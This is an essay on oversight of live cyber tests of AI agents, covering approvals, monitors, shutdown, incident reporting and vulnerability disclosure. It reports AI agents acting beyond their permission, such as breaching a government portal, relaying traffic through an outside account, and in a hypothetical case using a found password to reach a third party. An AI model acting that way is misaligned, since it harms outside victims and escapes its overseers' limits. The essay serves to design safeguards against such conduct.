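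Who should monitor a test is less clear. Chris Painter of METR told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their tests, because people cannot read so much data. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop preferred a combination of people, technical controls and AI monitors. However, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants warned that an agent's failure could unfold faster than people can respond. A sensible compromise is to let an automatic monitor stop a run but require a person to approve the restart.

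Under the guidance, outside auditors assess controls, monitoring and incident detection, but they do not approve individual tests. The earlier doubts about auditors whom developers choose themselves still apply.

### Who should hear about an incident?

The operator should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target. It should make any report the law requires, including to CISA or the police. After that, the agencies invite voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, covering near-misses as well as incidents. They want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Where appropriate, the public should hear about the incident as early as feasible.

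An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance neglects the victims. He says the four large developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, though his own tally is probably over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them.

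This criticism is a little unfair, since one of the ten practices covers coordinating with affected parties, but his evidence on delays is troubling. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached the government portal, partly because the breach took so long to discover. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that hears this late may have less than a week to save the evidence. An evaluation contract should therefore require that victims be told within a set number of hours after either company first suspects a breach.

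Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would help victims who sue for negligence. National Law Review also suggests that companies have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the findings are protected from disclosure in court. This could conflict with the agencies' wish for companies to share lessons. A Senate bill would go beyond voluntary practices by requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

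### Eight safeguards for government operations

In August 2026, Just Security published a separate list for the programme under which American companies may hack foreign criminal groups for the government. It proposed eight safeguards for any operation in the programme that uses AI:

1. Test the system on realistic, secure cyber ranges first.
2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for the work and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate, and notify Congress of each decision.
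3. Monitor the system in real time.
4. Build in ways to restrict it or shut it down, and train the operators to use them.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter.
6. Allow only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Increase the penalties for companies that break their contracts or act carelessly.
8. Require stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits, including to Congress.

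The October practices largely overlap with these on monitoring, shutdown and logs. They differ mainly on certification. The October practices treat the decision to start as a single judgement by an organisation's leadership, but Just Security divides it in two. An official with technical staff can assess whether an agent stays within its limits on a range. Sending that agent against a gang that rents servers in an allied country is a political decision, and an elected government should answer for it.

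The certificates would be confidential, but committees responsible for defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs would receive each approval or refusal and the reasons for it. Reporting refusals is useful because a department might otherwise keep resubmitting a doubtful system until somebody agreed. Current law on sensitive military cyber operations requires notice only to the defence committees, and only after the operation.

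Informing so many committees makes a leak more likely, and an administration that wants fast operations would probably resist doing so. The administration could partly address this objection by describing the system and its test results without naming any target.

A more serious weakness is that the certificate applies to an AI system, which can change, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's tests. A certificate should therefore cover one version of the model with one set of tools, and lapse when either changes. Each operation should still require its own approval, because a system fit for use against an isolated criminal server may be unfit for use in a shared data centre.

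### Rules of engagement

Penetration testers have long used written rules to agree on such limits with a network's owner. NIST included a template in its 2008 guide to security testing. The parties list the systems in scope, the permitted methods, the dates, the people involved and the network addresses the testers will attack from. They also agree on how to handle sensitive data and what would make them halt the test, and then both sides sign the document.

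The person who signs the authorisation must control the target. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers who had entered a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county, which owned the building, had not agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by accepting a customer's permission to attack a cloud host's systems.

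The owner of the system being tested decides who knows about the test, and may choose not to tell its own security staff to see how they react. Either the owner or the evaluation team can usually stop the test with a phone call.

This arrangement depends on testers who understand the agreement. Human testers who find an unexpected link to a supplier can stop and ask, but an agent might follow the link before anybody has read its log. The list of attacking addresses, which is partly there to help the owner tell the test from a real intrusion, can also become useless if an agent's traffic comes from an address that isn't on it. In July, OpenAI's agents relayed their traffic through an account on an outside service. Forcing all of an agent's traffic through one fixed gateway would solve much of this problem.

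### Supervised attacks on banks

Financial regulators have developed a stricter version for the working systems of banks and other financial firms. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published the TIBER-EU framework in 2018. Since January 2025, DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has required firms selected by the authorities to do similar tests, normally at least every three years.

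A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints a small control team, and almost no other employees know about the test. The team proposes which critical services and systems to include, the firm's board approves the scope, and the authority validates it. Specialists then study who might realistically attack the firm and how. The testers turn that research into a plan, which the control team and the authority must accept.

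The testers attack for at least 12 weeks while the firm's defenders believe that any intrusion they notice is real. The leader of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or an important service. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs. Finally, the authority attests that the test met the rules.

If a bank's technology supplier is within the scope of a test, DORA also requires the bank to make sure that the supplier takes part, and the bank remains responsible for the test. Evaluators could apply the same principle to any company whose systems an agent might plausibly reach.

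This process is a poor fit for AI agents. Testers are supposed to imitate a known kind of attacker, but a frontier model may find its own method and abandon the approved plan. EU rules require testers to have references and years of experience, which a new model doesn't have. Regular progress meetings suit people who work over several months, but they would do little to control a model that can finish AISI's hardest range in less than a day.

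The control team may also help testers who get stuck, for example by giving them a login. This saves time when examining the bank's defences, but evaluators measuring a model have to record the help and score the rest of the attack separately.

| | Rules of engagement | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the scope? | The owner and the tester | The firm's board, with validation by the authority |
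| Who knows? | Whoever the owner chooses | The control team, the authority and the hired specialists |
| Who can halt it? | The owner or the tester | The leader of the control team |
| What does an AI agent change? | It may cross a limit before anybody notices | It may leave the approved plan, and it has no track record |

The banking model is the better starting point for AI tests because several people must agree before a live attack begins. But it is expensive and slow, so it suits a handful of important tests each year.

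### An illustration: testing a model on a company's network

In this hypothetical example, a developer has a new model that completes every closed range it has tried. The developer wants to know whether the model can steal a file from a working company without the company's security team noticing. A furniture manufacturer agrees to be the target for ten days (setting C). A private evaluator will run the test, with the model on the developer's servers.

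| Decision | Who signs | Evidence needed | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a live test worth the risk? | A senior executive at the developer, outside the model's team | Range results with a second scaffold and a larger budget; the question that remains | A safer test answers the question |
| May the evaluator use the model with lowered safeguards? | The same executive | A security check of the evaluator | The end date, a new model version or a stolen access key |
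| What may the model enter and do? | An officer who can commit the manufacturer | A map of the systems and who controls them; tested backups; a list of banned actions | The manufacturer withdraws, or its network changes |
| May the model use rented systems? | The manufacturer's cloud host | The same map, with the dates | The host withdraws |
| Do the barriers and monitors work? | An independent reviewer | Failed attempts to leave the scope; a timed shutdown drill | A monitor fails, or a new connection appears |
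| May the test start? | The developer's executive, the evaluator's head and the manufacturer's control lead | All the approvals above, still valid | Any unplanned stop |
| May it restart? | The same three people and the reviewer | The cause, the repair and a replay | Another unplanned stop |
| Is it over? | The manufacturer's control lead | Proof that the model's accounts and files are gone | Not applicable |

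The control lead is a senior manager at the manufacturer who knows about the test and is available throughout. The chief executive, the company's lawyer and the head of IT also know, but the security team does not. If the team notices the intrusion and wants to shut down the factory or call the police, the control lead must intervene. The control lead must also be able to tell quickly whether suspicious activity is part of the test, because a real attack could happen in the same week.

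The three companies should agree before the test on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* notes that in joint cyber exercises, one team may count an alert as a success while another expects the defenders to contain the attack. In this test, the model succeeds if it copies a decoy file from the payroll server. The rules forbid it from touching employees' real records, which it has no reason to do. The defenders succeed if they cut the model off before it gets the file. If they raise an alert but nobody acts on it, the evaluator records that separately.

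During the test, the developer, the evaluator and the manufacturer can each stop the model without giving a reason. An automatic monitor can stop it too. None of them can restart it alone.

Suppose that on the second day, the model finds a forgotten password for a company that services the factory's machines. It tries to connect to the company's systems, but the gateway blocks the attempt and the monitor ends the run. Nobody has entered those systems, so this is probably a near-miss under the October definitions. The manufacturer should still tell the service company that its password was exposed.

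The team then has to decide whether to continue. It could cancel the password, confirm that the gateway would block the same attempt again, and ask the reviewer to look for similar links. If the reviewer finds several more, the team should end the test even though the gateway worked, because the map of the network was wrong and the manufacturer consented based on poor information.

If the model had entered the service company's systems, every approval would lapse immediately. The evaluator, which the contract makes responsible for this, would notify the company that day and give it the relevant logs.

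The evaluation team should also handle the logs carefully, because they may contain passwords, business secrets and a working method of attack. The October guidance recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct what an agent did, but National Law Review points out that this can conflict with privacy rules and with a company's schedule for deleting data. The manufacturer's consent should therefore state where the logs will be stored, who may read them and when the evaluator will delete them. It should also bar the developer from training a model on them without further permission.

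### Reporting the flaws that a model finds

Some of the weaknesses a model finds will affect only the manufacturer, such as a badly chosen password. The evaluator reports these to the manufacturer privately. Others will be flaws in products that thousands of companies use. For these, the usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two then publish the details. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely.

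In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published advice for software makers on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), they recommend acknowledging a report ideally within two or three business days and promising not to treat good-faith research as hacking. They advise against silent fixes and blanket confidentiality agreements, and say makers should assign a public reference number even to flaws they find themselves.

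An evaluator should find a working contact before the test, at least for the main products on the target network, because reports of security problems can go unanswered. A researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found some of CISA's own cloud access keys in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a journalist asked about it.

In the illustration, the evaluator would report product flaws, and the contract would prevent the developer and the manufacturer from forbidding it. The evaluator would tell the manufacturer first if the manufacturer needed to protect itself while waiting for a fix. A developer might prefer to keep a flaw secret so it could test its next model on the same problem, but a better comparison between models does not justify leaving every other user of the product exposed.

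A voluntary incident report to the NSA poses a problem if it describes an unpatched flaw, because the agency's hackers could use the flaw. Under the October guidance, the report should cover the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, which an evaluator can often describe without including a working exploit. The evaluator could add the technical details once the maker has released a fix.

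### On a closed range

In setting A, the tester controls every machine, so most of the signatures in the illustration are unnecessary. No outside owner has to consent, no cloud customer needs protection and no security team has to be kept unaware of the test. The developer's leadership can approve a whole class of tests after one risk assessment, provided that every run uses the approved model version and network design.

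The team has to repeat the basic checks on internet access and fictional company names before each run, and a monitor needs the power to end it. If the model escapes, the organisation that operates the range must notify the victims, as it would after a live test.

The team also needs to report flaws the model finds in real software, even when it finds them on a cyber range, because these simulated networks often run the same operating systems and routers as real companies.

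### Against a foreign target

In setting E, an official with the legal power to order the operation takes the owner's place. That official should specify the purpose, the target, the permitted effects and the model version in the approval. A second official, who has seen the range results, should sign that the agent is fit for this operation. The signature would be more credible if the second official worked outside the unit that wants to use the agent.

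The target cannot halt the test or warn the operators that the agent has accidentally entered a hospital's systems. The operators may also lose contact with the agent. The agent should therefore have permission to act only for a short period, and stop when that period ends unless somebody renews the permission.

Secrecy affects reporting more than any other step. The agency will not notify the target and will seldom tell the public. Congressional committees therefore become the main outside check, so Just Security's proposal to inform them of certification decisions matters more here than in any commercial test. Newly discovered flaws would go through the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so the maker of the flawed product might not hear about them for years.

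The choice is harder when the agent enters an innocent company's systems by mistake. Under the October practices, the operator would notify the company, and the NSA (2026) described that guidance as particularly important for people who protect the military's own systems. But a warning could expose the operation. CISA or an allied government's cyber agency could tell the company how to find and remove the intruder without naming the source. The official who approves the operation should settle this in advance, because afterwards the agency will have strong reasons to stay silent.
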